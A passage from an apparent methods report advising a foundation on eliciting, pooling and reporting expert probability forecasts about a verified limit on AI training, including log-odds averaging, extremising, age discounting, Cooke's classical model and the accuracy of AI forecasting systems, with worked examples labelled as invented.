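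This saved effort and kept people to subjects they understood, but it left many areas with few ratings. The researchers had to leave 29 areas out of the ranking because fewer than three people had rated them on one scale or the other. The area that came first, on how new abilities emerge as models grow, got a perfect 5 for importance from three people and an average of 4.25 for tractability from four, and the product of the two gave it an overall score of 21.25. If a fourth person had rated its importance at a neutral 3, its score would have fallen to 19.1 and it would have dropped to joint fourth. Research on detecting hidden abilities in models was rated by 16 people, so one more opinion would hardly have changed its score.

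People who rate only their own fields may also favour them. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this because the survey was anonymous. Assigning some areas at random would let staff see whether insiders rate an area more highly than outsiders do. With 53 people, getting ten ratings for every area would require each person to rate about 20 areas, half of which could be outside their specialty.

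For the foundation's single question, every panelist should forecast the main event, but only the relevant specialists need to answer each supporting question. Staff can then add the specialists' estimates and reasoning to the briefing for the other panelists.

### What a briefing should contain

A briefing for the foundation's panel should open with the exact question and the rule for resolving it, including how the rule treats awkward cases such as a limit imposed by Congress. Next, it should give current facts, each with its source and the date staff last checked it. It should then describe a few past cases, explain how each resembles and differs from this one, and give the best argument on each side. Four or five pages is about as much as busy people will read carefully.

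A single background figure can change a forecast. LEAP asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist in 2030, and showed panellists a starting figure of 2% from an early version of an economics paper. The newer version gives a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast was 18%, which is nine times the figure panellists saw but only about four times the revised one. An expert who reached 18% by assuming ninefold growth would have said 37% if shown the revised figure, but one who estimated 2030 use directly might still have said 18%.

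Earlier estimates of the answer are riskier still, because people tend to stay near a number they have just read, which is called anchoring. Background material for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, of which four were 5% and none was above 10%. The AI experts' median forecasts were in the same range, and a commenter on the results suspected the experts had been reluctant to stray far from the list. One participant, whose own estimate was 22%, thought others had treated 10% as the pessimists' position and had not wanted to go beyond it. The list can't have had the same effect on everyone, since the superforecasters had it too and gave much lower estimates. Many of the experts would also have known the estimates already. But the foundation would gain little by including such estimates, so its briefing should leave out all earlier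 forecasts of a verified limit, including its staff's 10%.

One-sided reading can do as much damage even if it contains no probabilities, just as one speaker's case moved the newcomers at the Harvard event on AI risk. The foundation could ask someone who expects a limit and someone who doesn't to write a page each and check the other's facts. Half the panel should read the pages in one order and half in the other. This balances any advantage from being read first or second, though 12 people are too few to measure it. If forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of six has a standard error of about 9 points.

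### Three estimates and what happens between them

The foundation's panel should make its first estimate before it gets the briefing. A week before the meeting, staff send each panellist the question and the resolution rule, and ask for a private probability with a few sentences of reasons. They then send the dated briefing, without anyone's forecasts in it, and ask for a second private estimate and the fact that most changed the panellist's mind. In the US government workshop, participants received colleagues' forecasts and historical data together. Separating the two lets staff see how the briefing alone affects the estimates.

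Staff then circulate the panellists' reasons and second estimates without names. The facilitator opens the discussion by asking whether anybody read the question differently. She then turns to the reasons behind the highest and lowest estimates and invites anyone to defend or attack them, with the minister speaking late. Afterwards, everyone gives a final private estimate and explains any change.

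Four panellists' answers might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Panellist | First | After briefing | After discussion | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economist | 40% | 20% | 15% | "I didn't know that laboratories calculate perplexity differently." |
| Diplomat | 40% | 30% | 30% | "I'd missed Anthropic's delay. It takes the pressure off." |
| Historian | 40% | 40% | 25% | "I was counting a limit imposed by Congress." |
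| Former tournament forecaster | 15% | 15% | 25% | "Most people seemed to be higher." |

The average falls from 34% to 26% and then to 24%, but the panellists' explanations show that the change was more complicated than a gradual move towards an answer. The economist had not worked on verification, and her drop of 20 points shows how unreliable her first answer was. The diplomat's forecast was out of date. The briefing worked as intended in both cases, but staff should be suspicious if many panellists move towards the same figure and can't name a fact that changed their minds.

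The historian had overlooked part of the resolution rule, so her first two estimates were for a different question. Staff should exclude them from any comparison and check whether anyone else made the same mistake. The former tournament forecaster learned only that she was in a minority. Staff can ask her whether any of the arguments persuaded her. If none did, they should record the 15% beside the 25% and not treat the narrower spread of final estimates as a sign that the evidence has become clearer.

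A panellist who gives the same number all three times is harder to interpret. She may already have known everything in the briefing, or she may have ignored it. Staff can ask her which fact in the briefing counts most strongly against her forecast, and what number she would give if that fact were twice as important as she thinks.

The foundation can also find out whether the briefing and discussion help its own panel. It should have panelists make the same three estimates for five or six questions that resolve in 2027, then calculate a Brier score for each stage. If the scores improve after the briefing but not after the discussion, the next panel can skip the call. One set of questions won't be enough to decide this, but a funder that runs a panel every year would have a useful record by the end of 2028.

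## Combining the answers and discounting old ones

The foundation's trustees will probably want a single number from the panel. Staff can get quite different numbers from the same answers, depending on the formula they use and the weight they give old forecasts. Suppose five people put the chance of a verified limit by the end of 2028 at 10%, 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%.

### Means, medians and log odds

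The mean of these forecasts is 34% and the median, or middle forecast, is 30%. A third method averages the log odds. Staff turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and take the natural logarithm. A forecast of 50% has log odds of zero, and lower forecasts have negative log odds.

| Forecast | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1111 | −2.1972 |
| 20% | 0.2500 | −1.3863 |
| 30% | 0.4286 | −0.8473 |
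| 50% | 1.0000 | 0 |
| 60% | 1.5000 | 0.4055 |

The log odds add up to −4.0253, so their average L is −0.8051. Staff then convert this back into a probability:

1/(1 + e^(−L)) = 1/(1 + e^0.8051) ≈ 0.31

The three results are close because nobody gave a forecast near 0% or 100%. If the lowest forecast had been 0.1% instead of 10%, the median would still be 30% and the mean would fall only to 32%, but averaging log odds would give 15%. This sensitivity to extreme forecasts is useful if the forecaster knows something decisive, but harmful if she picked a tiny number carelessly. With log odds, a single forecast of exactly 0% would make the pooled forecast 0% regardless of the others, so staff who use this method need to set a minimum, such as 1%.

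A blog post, *Average probabilities, not log odds*, defends the mean with the case of two experts who say 1% and 10%. The mean is 5.5%, while averaging log odds gives 3.2%. The mean is exactly right if one expert is correct and nobody knows which, since the chance is then half of 1% plus half of 10%. Averaging log odds makes more sense if each expert has seen part of the evidence. Unlike the mean, it also gives the same result whether staff pool the forecasts before or after everyone has taken a piece of news into account, as long as all the panellists agree on how strongly the news bears on the question.

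Tests on real forecasts slightly favour averaging log odds. In 2014, Ville Satopää and colleagues compared several formulas using forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 questions about world politics. The average of log odds beat both the mean and the median. The table shows Brier scores (lower is better) on 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

| Formula | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
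|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Average of log odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Switching from the mean to log odds improved the score by 0.006 to 0.008, while giving more weight to recent forecasts improved it by 0.013 to 0.016. On 330 of the later questions, the three formulas scored nearly the same, between 0.090 and 0.094, when recent forecasts counted more. Most Metaculus questions have dozens of forecasters, so one careless answer matters less there than on a panel of five. For a small panel whose forecasts are all between 10% and 90%, any of the three formulas is suitable, as long as staff choose one before they see the answers.

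### Extremising

Pooled forecasts are often too cautious. Suppose two panellists both start at 50% and each learns a different fact that raises her forecast to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. All three formulas give 75%. But someone who knew both facts, and could treat them as independent, would multiply the odds and get 9 to 1, or 90%. Extremising corrects for this by pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%. Staff multiply the average log odds by a factor d greater than 1:

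L′ = d × L

With d = 2, the 75% becomes 90%. But if both panellists had learned the same fact from the same briefing, 75% would already be right, and extremising would count that fact twice. The foundation's panellists read the same four or five pages and then hear one another's reasons, so they share most of their evidence when they make their final estimates.

Satopää and colleagues found that the best factor for their questions was somewhere between about 1.2 and 3.9. On the Metaculus questions, a factor of 1.55 improved the score for log odds from 0.116 to 0.111, but the analyst chose that factor after seeing the outcomes. Forecasters on the platform were also underconfident in its early years, so a correction that suited them may not suit later forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models also hedge towards 50%, giving perhaps 60% to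 an event that should get 85%.

Pushing away from 50% can also be a push in the wrong direction. The five forecasts pool to 31%, and a factor of 1.5 lowers this to 23%. But suppose that all five forecasters started from a base rate of 10% and that their separate evidence raised their forecasts. Their evidence then points upwards, and staff should push the pooled forecast away from 10%:

L′ = −2.1972 + 1.5 × (−0.8051 + 2.1972) = −0.1090

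This gives 47%. The same forecasts and factor can therefore produce 23% or 47%, depending on the probability staff think the panellists started from. For an event with as little precedent as a verified limit, nobody knows the right starting point, so the foundation shouldn't extremise at all.

### Cooke's classical model

The statistician Roger Cooke's "classical model" gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions, whereas the methods described so far count every forecaster equally. The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the experts don't know the answers, but the organisers do or soon will. For each quantity, experts usually give a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below her 5th percentiles, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th.

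The calibration score measures how surprising the actual pattern would be if the expert's percentiles were accurate. Let pᵢ be these four expected shares and sᵢ the shares that occurred over N questions. The mismatch is

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

and the score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2 × N × I. The table shows two invented experts who have each answered ten questions.

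| | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Engineer | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Strategist | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

The strategist's ranges are much too narrow, since six of the ten answers fell outside them. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, to discourage experts from getting a good calibration score with uselessly wide ones. The combined score is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. If the strategist's information score is 2 and the engineer's is 1, their combined scores are about 0.004 and 0.83, so the strategist gets less than 1% of the weight. Organisers usually also set a minimum calibration score, below which an expert gets no weight.

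Experts are often poorly calibrated. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. The differences between experts don't seem to be due to luck. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, randomly shuffled answers among the members of each panel in 49 studies and found that chance could not produce differences as large as those in the original panels.

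Nobody usually learns the answers to the questions the organisers care about, so it is harder to show that the weights improve those answers. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and scored the combined judgement on the other 20%. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if there were no real difference between them.

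But the weighted panels scored higher overall because their ranges were narrower. On questions not used to set the weights, their calibration score was about 75% of the equally weighted panels', but their information score was about twice as high. A funder who mainly wants to avoid surprises might prefer equal weights.

Other researchers have got weaker results. Robert Clemen left out one test question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same method and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke object that the method is biased against performance weights, because when researchers leave out a question that an expert answered badly, her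 weight rises for exactly that question. They also point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from the published ones. Cooke invented the model, though, so his defence of it isn't independent.

### Test questions for AI strategy

For a panel on AI, the main difficulty is finding test questions that resemble the real one. Participants in the 33 studies answered between seven and 17 of them. In December 2026, the foundation could write ten numerical questions that resolve by the end of April 2027, such as:

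- the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate that METR publishes by 31 March
- the amount that OpenAI reports spending on federal lobbying in the first quarter
- the number of members of Congress who sponsor a bill to let regulators block training runs
- the number of days between Anthropic's announcement of its delay and the start of pre-training

The lobbying and sponsorship questions at least concern how companies and legislators react. Questions about past inspection regimes, such as how many inspections an agency carried out in a given year, could resolve immediately, but the historian might know the answers while the engineer would be guessing. None of these questions would test whether someone can predict a bargain between two chief executives.

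Staff could also reuse old forecasting questions about AI, although panellists may remember the outcomes. AI questions have been hard for forecasters in general. According to *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.210 on AI questions and 0.127 on all questions.

Himmelstein (2021) calls the shortage of resolved questions the "cold start problem". Past accuracy is the best predictor of future accuracy, but organisers can't measure it until some questions have resolved. In the meantime, researchers have tried comparing each person with the crowd's average. For AI strategy, that would penalise anyone who notices something important before the others do.

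Budescu and Chen, in *Identifying expertise and using it to extract the Wisdom of the Crowds*, propose a measure that could help such a person once some questions have resolved. They calculate how much each forecaster changes the group's score and drop those who make it worse. Someone with a mediocre record can still contribute a lot if she is right when the others are wrong. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) goes further and recommends relying on small crowds of elite forecasters. But such advice is based on questions that resolve quickly, and in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to estimates of long-run risk.

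Metaculus used to publish a "Metaculus Prediction", which weighted forecasters by their records and extremised the result (moved it closer to 0% or 100%), as Metaculus explained in an analysis of its AI forecasts. On questions that resolved in 2021, the Metaculus Prediction had a Brier score of 0.107, slightly better than the ordinary crowd forecast's 0.108. Metaculus has since retired it.

The classical model takes a lot of work, as Hanea and Nane acknowledge in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, so for a single grant the foundation should weight its panellists equally. It can still use ten test questions to find people like the strategist, show them their results, and let them widen their ranges before they answer the main question.

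### Giving old forecasts less weight

Forecasting platforms discount old forecasts partly because many forecasters don't update them. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, and takes a median in which newer forecasts count more. The forecast in position n gets a weight proportional to e^√n. With 100 forecasters, the newest ten have more than 40% of the weight. The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age, so an old forecast keeps its influence if nobody has made a newer one.

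By default, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster renews it. Metaculus sends a reminder first, and the forecaster can reaffirm the forecast with one click. Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* introduced this feature to separate outdated forecasts from those that people still stand by.

The Good Judgment Project's formula gave more weight to forecasters who had good records and updated their forecasts often. *Kairosis* (2024) describes a method that estimates when the crowd's opinion last shifted and gives more weight to forecasts made since then. This suits subjects where news comes in bursts, as it did in September 2026, but five forecasts are far too few to show when opinion shifted.

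Discarding old forecasts also leaves a smaller crowd. In *The Wisdom of Timely Crowds*, Himmelstein, Budescu and Han (2023) examine this trade-off using data from a competition where volunteers forecast world events weeks or months ahead, and from a European Central Bank survey with forecasts up to several years ahead. Forecasts tend to improve as an event approaches, and averages tend to improve as they include more people, so the best formula has to balance recency against crowd size. They also note that comparing an early forecast with a late one isn't a fair test of two people's skill, because the later forecaster had more information.

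Suppose now that the foundation's five forecasts have different ages, and that staff halve the weight of a forecast for every six months since its author made it. A forecast a months old then has weight

w = 2^(−a/6)

| Forecaster | Forecast | Age in months | Weight | Log odds | Weight × log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty lawyer | 10% | 18 | 0.1250 | −2.1972 | −0.2747 |
| Security analyst | 20% | 12 | 0.2500 | −1.3863 | −0.3466 |
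| Chip engineer | 30% | 6 | 0.5000 | −0.8473 | −0.4236 |
| Former regulator | 50% | 1 | 0.8909 | 0 | 0 |
| Investor | 60% | 0 | 1.0000 | 0.4055 | 0.4055 |
| Total | | | 2.7659 | | −0.6394 |

Staff divide the total in the last column by the total weight and convert the result into a probability:

L = −0.6394/2.7659 = −0.2312

1/(1 + e^0.2312) ≈ 0.44

The pooled forecast rises from 31% to 44% although nobody has changed their mind. The regulator and the investor now have 68% of the weight between them.

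### How far to trust the 44%

The six-month half-life is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Half-life | Pooled forecast |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 51% |
| 6 months | 44% |
| 12 months | 38% |
| 24 months | 35% |
| No discount for age | 31% |

All five figures are above the foundation's 20% threshold for funding verification research, so the choice of half-life doesn't affect this grant. If the threshold were 40%, the half-life would determine whether the foundation made the grant, and staff who chose the half-life after seeing the table would in effect be deciding whether to fund the research.

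Repeating a panel is one way to check whether a six-month half-life is reasonable. Suppose that fresh forecasts typically miss the best possible estimate by 20 percentage points, a variance of 400, and that news moves people's forecasts by about 8 points over nine months. That adds a variance of 64/9, or about 7, for each month of age, so an 18-month-old forecast has an error variance of about 400 + 128 = 528. If errors are independent, each forecast's weight should be inversely proportional to its variance, so the lawyer should get about three-quarters (400/528) of the investor's weight, instead of an eighth. With weights like these for all five forecasters, the pooled figure is 33%. The inputs are invented, but the example shows that age adds little to the error of forecasts that were poor when fresh, so a short half-life makes sense only if news changes the answer a great deal.

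Recent forecasts may also reflect an overreaction to news. The investor answered a day or two after Anthropic announced its delay. If the excitement wore off, and he settled at 45% and the regulator at 35%, the pooled forecast with a six-month half-life would fall from 44% to 34%. With equal weights it would fall only from 31% to 26%, so discounting old forecasts doubles the effect of overreaction in this case. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reports that the platform's forecasts were less accurate on questions where people updated more. This is weak evidence of overreaction, since people probably update most on hard questions.

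A forecast's age is a poor guide to whether it is out of date, so discounting old forecasts can discard knowledge that is still good. If the lawyer is the only panelist who understands treaties, discounting her forecast removes most of the panel's knowledge of treaties along with her outdated information.

### Asking again

Staff can send all five people a dated briefing and ask for new forecasts instead of choosing a half-life. The answers might be as follows (again invented).

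| Forecaster | Old | New | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty lawyer | 10% | 25% | "I never expected four laboratories to endorse the same thing." |
| Security analyst | 20% | 20% | "I've followed all of it. Still nobody has let an inspector in." |
| Chip engineer | 30% | 35% | "Perplexity might work as a common measure." |
| Former regulator | 50% | 45% | "The delay was voluntary, so it counts for less than I thought." |
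| Investor | 60% | 50% | "I answered just after Anthropic's announcement." |

Averaging the log odds now gives 34%, a little above the result with equal weights and well below the result with the half-life. Different answers could have brought the average nearer to 44%. Staff could only have learned by asking that the analyst's old forecast was still current and the investor's new one was hasty. At half an hour each and $150 an hour, the five new forecasts would cost $375.

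Staff should discount answers by age only when they can't reach the people who gave them, as with some old published forecasts. They should then report the figure with and without the discount, and state the half-life. If they can reach only some of the five people, they should report the new answers separately from the old ones.

### Reporting a split panel

Any formula for combining forecasts can hide a disagreement. Suppose that six of the foundation's 12 panellists give final forecasts of 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 15%, and the other six give 60%, 60%, 65%, 70%, 70% and 80%. The average of log odds is 31%, the same as if all 12 had said 31%. The median is 37.5%, which is not close to anyone's forecast. The median can also move a lot when one panellist changes her mind. If the panellist at 15% changes her forecast to 65%, the median jumps to 60%, while the average of log odds rises only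 to 35%.

Averaging people's ranges causes a similar problem. If one panellist is 90% sure that a limit will come between 2027 and 2029, and another that it will come between 2035 and 2045, averaging the ends gives 2031 to 2037. That range leaves out everything the first panellist thought likely and most of what the second did. In 18 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke examined, averaging experts' percentiles this way produced ranges that failed a standard test of accuracy. Staff should instead average the probabilities for each year, which keeps both possibilities in the combined forecast.

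A report to the trustees could read: "Six panellists put the chance of a verified limit between 5% and 15%, and six put it between 60% and 80%. Most of the lower group expect Congress to do nothing before the deadline, and most of the higher group expect a law in 2027. We would fund verification research if we accepted the higher group's figures, but not if we accepted the lower group's." Below this, staff should list all 12 forecasts anonymously, each with its date and the forecaster's field. The trustees can then see that they are choosing between two views of Congress. If they still want one number, the mean of 38% is the easiest to defend, because it is the right figure if they think the two groups are equally likely to be correct.

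### Checking somebody else's figure

A reader of a published figure, such as "experts see a 31% chance", should first look for the exact question, the dates of the answers and the number of people who gave them, and then for the formula used to combine the answers. Suppose ten panellists give an event a 1% chance and two give it 60%. The median is 1%, the average of log odds gives about 2%, and the mean is 11%. All three are honest summaries, but they could lead to very different headlines. If a publisher gives both a mean and a median and they are far apart, a few people probably disagree strongly with the rest.

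If the publisher has released the individual answers, the reader can recalculate the figure with each of the three formulas in a few minutes, using a spreadsheet. The reader can also leave out each forecaster in turn and note how far the result moves. Any discount for age or extremising factor should be in the published method, and the reader should recalculate the figure without either. If the publisher gives only a single number, with no spread and no dates, the reader can't tell whether the panel agreed or was evenly split, and should ask for the individual answers before basing a decision on the figure.

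## Adding AI forecasters to the panel

The foundation could also buy forecasts from AI systems, which are much cheaper to consult repeatedly than people. FutureSearch, a forecasting start-up, takes ten minutes and charges a few dollars per forecast, while human superforecasters can take a week and charge more than $10,000, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best AI systems now forecast about as well as skilled people on questions that resolve within months, but nobody has shown that they can do so on questions like the foundation's.

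### From a news search to a probability

Most AI forecasters combine a general-purpose language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with a program that guides its research. The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs several copies of a model on the same question. Each copy searches the news, uses the results to choose further searches, and then produces a probability with its reasoning. The probabilities can differ because one copy misses an important article or starts from the wrong base rate. A supervising model then compares the copies' reasoning, looks up disputed facts and produces a single probability. Finally, the system moves this probability further from 50% to correct for hedging.

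The supervisor's performance depends on its instructions. When Alur and colleagues had a model just read all the forecasts and choose a final number, it gave outliers too much weight and did worse than a plain average. It did better when it searched for evidence where the forecasts disagreed.

Metaculus runs simpler bots, which search the news and then answer the same prompt five times. The prompt has the model write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each answer. It also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly, which is sensible for most subjects but risky for AI. In the spring of 2026, the best of these bots came 18th out of 173, so more elaborate programs now have an advantage.

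Staff can rerun an AI forecaster whenever there is fresh news. If they had run one on 11 and 13 September 2026, they could have seen how the four laboratories' endorsement of a slower pace changed its forecast. But a language model can learn about events after its training data ends only through searches. On Daily Oracle, a test of predictions about news events, models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by about a fifth over four years as their training data aged. Access to news articles reduced the loss but didn't remove it. Even a new forecast can therefore rest on outdated information. Staff should have the system list the events it relied on, with their dates, and check whether anything important is missing, such as the June directive on Anthropic's models.

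### Accuracy in late 2026

ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs, compares AI systems with superforecasters on two types of question. It generates dataset questions automatically from records such as economic statistics and share prices, and takes market questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If the leading system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time (p = 0.41), so the result is compatible with equal accuracy but doesn't prove it. Cassi's system was also the first to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

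In Longitudinal Expert AI Panel results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. AI has only drawn level so far, but 2030 already looks late. Some of the panel's superforecasters also doubted that beating the score would mean much. According to Good Judgment, one pointed out that the organisers test several systems every two weeks, so one system will eventually beat it by luck.

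Metaculus pits a team of the ten best bots against ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the platform. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(p_bots/p_pros)

where each p is the probability a team gave to what actually happened. Zero means that the teams did equally well. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the bots averaged −0.26 in the latest season, compared with −1.25 in the spring and about −20 a year before that. If every question had been yes-or-no, −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did, and −0.26 would mean 0.3% less. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The best individuals are still human, since four of the professionals beat every bot.

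On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AI systems came second and fifth in the four-month contest, which is open to anyone. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with the AI start-up Preseen, had already compared such tournament successes to "exhibition results". Metaculus's contest between bots and its professional forecasters is better evidence because both teams answer the same questions and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

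### The dispute over parity

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, rejects the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it mainly objects that the superforecasters' score dates from 2024, when they worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that it has to adjust statistically for the different questions AI systems have answered since then, and that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn of 2026.

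The Metaculus contests address part of this objection. In the spring, the professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it and see one another's forecasts, while the bots had 90 minutes. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's statement that its professionals led "by a large margin", but the spring and summer results have since made that statement out of date. However, the professionals couldn't revise their answers after the three days, so the contests don't show how bots compare with people who follow a question for months, as superforecasters usually do.

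Good Judgment also argues that many market questions need little judgement. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can largely answer from climate data. The Forecasting Research Institute replies, in effect, that market questions often concern new, one-off events. A more serious problem is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price. An earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no forecaster on ForecastBench had beaten the price it received, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Scores on market questions therefore give little evidence that either adds information beyond the price.

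Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system matched the market on US interest rate decisions. The system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market data. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters gave a cut a 100% chance, while the market gave it a little over 90%. The superforecasters were right, but their advantage was less than 0.01 on the Brier scale and came from a single decision. Alur and colleagues found more encouraging evidence for AI on 1,610 prediction-market questions. Their system was slightly less accurate than the market, but combining the two was more accurate than the market alone.

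That test used past events, so the answers could have leaked to the model. A search for old news can return an article written after the outcome, or the model's training data may include the outcome. Telling a model to pretend it doesn't know the answer works badly. Alur and colleagues built a system to detect leaks. They also made forecasts on open markets and got similar results, though the sample was small. ForecastBench's current leaderboard and the Metaculus contests avoid the problem by using questions about the future. The foundation should do the same, and not judge a system by how well it forecasts the events of autumn 2026 after the fact.

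All these tests still favour short horizons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of ForecastBench's questions have resolved, mostly those with the nearest dates. The questions in Metaculus's spring contest all resolved between January and May.

### Copies of one opinion

An organiser could run a panel made up entirely of AI systems that discuss their forecasts. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested this on 202 resolved Metaculus questions. Groups of three models forecast separately, read each other's forecasts and reasons, and forecast again. When GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were grouped together and given the same background information, deliberating improved their accuracy by about 4% (p = 0.017). Groups of three copies of one model did slightly worse after deliberating, though this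 could be chance.

The evidence for this improvement is weak. Schneider and Schramm tested four arrangements, and the simplest correction for this, multiplying the p-value by four, would have raised it to 0.068, above the usual threshold of 0.05. But the difference between mixed groups and groups of identical models makes sense, because copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Extra background information didn't significantly improve the models' forecasts, so a careful briefing may help an AI system less than it helps a person. Adding more bots doesn't guarantee better forecasts. In Metaculus's summer contest, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the best ten.

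Suppose the errors of the foundation's 12 panellists have a correlation of 0.6, so that their average has an error variance of 0.63. Staff add 12 runs of one AI system, each as accurate as a panellist. The runs' errors have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.5 with the panellists' errors. The average of the runs alone has an error variance of 0.91, and the average of all 24 forecasts has

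(0.63 + 0.91 + 2 × 0.5)/4 ≈ 0.64

In this invented example, the AI forecasts add nothing, but if their errors had a correlation of only 0.2 with the panellists' errors, the result would be 0.49, a large improvement. No one seems to have measured the real correlation on strategic questions. It may be high, because AI systems learn from the same articles, reports and forum posts that panellists read. Skilled people and AI systems have also both repeatedly underestimated AI progress, which suggests that they share some errors.

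### Simulated experts

Some questions about AI risk need people who know both AI and another field, such as biology or computer security. One proposed substitute is a language model told to answer as an expert. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, security, risk modelling and governance, describes a method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. The method divides a threat into steps and estimates how much AI would help an attacker with each. To make this practical for many threats, its developers experimented with both human and simulated experts. A related study used both kinds of expert to estimate, from AI systems' scores on hacking tests, how likely real attacks would be to succeed.

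Simulating experts saves time and money, but it doesn't supply missing evidence. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give informed judgements without earlier data to calibrate on, and a simulated expert has no private data on real attacks to learn from. It may also imitate a distinctive point of view poorly. According to Forecasting Research Institute staff cited in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an AI forecaster told to assume that powerful AI will arrive soon raises all its estimates about AI without really working out the implications.

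As a small check, staff can ask a simulated lawyer whether two rivals may legally agree on a limit before the foundation's competition lawyer answers the same question, then have her grade its answer. If the answer includes a point she had missed, the simulated lawyer is useful as a source of ideas, but that wouldn't justify counting it as another lawyer when staff average the forecasts.

### Four untested kinds of forecast

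*The AI Forecasting Agenda* lists four kinds of forecast for which AI systems are still unproven: conditional forecasts, causal forecasts, forecasts of AI progress, and long-term forecasts. The foundation needs all four, because it wants to know how likely a limit is if verification works, whether its grant would make a limit more likely, how fast AI will advance, and what will have happened by the end of 2028.

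When the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year ago, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Institute staff believe the systems have improved but are still worse than top superforecasters. Causal forecasts are harder to test because nobody can rerun history without the intervention. The institute is therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Nobody knows how well results from the game will carry over to real institutions such as Congress.

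In the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI seems to have solved one in September. Failures like this may all reflect one large surprise, or the usual habit of starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly may work badly for forecasting AI progress. If the habit is the cause, an AI forecaster that follows it will keep making the same mistake.

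Long-term forecasts can look convincing even when no one can check them. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, FutureSearch's system took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. It gave sensible reasons, including that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that clinical trials are slow. But it described the goal as extraordinarily hard "without transformative AI acceleration", and a forecast for 2040 should include the chance of that acceleration. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI start-up Mantic, thinks people are still better at forecasting years ahead, although good AI forecasters are too new for a rigorous test.

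### Dividing the work

The table gives a reasonable division of labour for the foundation, with the basis for each part.

| Task | Who should lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Update forecasts of near-term signs, such as a published check of a training run by June 2027 | AI systems | Evidence from contests lasting a few months, mostly on other subjects |
| Notice news that may have made the panel's forecasts stale | AI systems | Conjecture, based on their speed and low cost |
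| Choose the question and write the resolution rule | People | Conjecture, since the contests supply finished questions |
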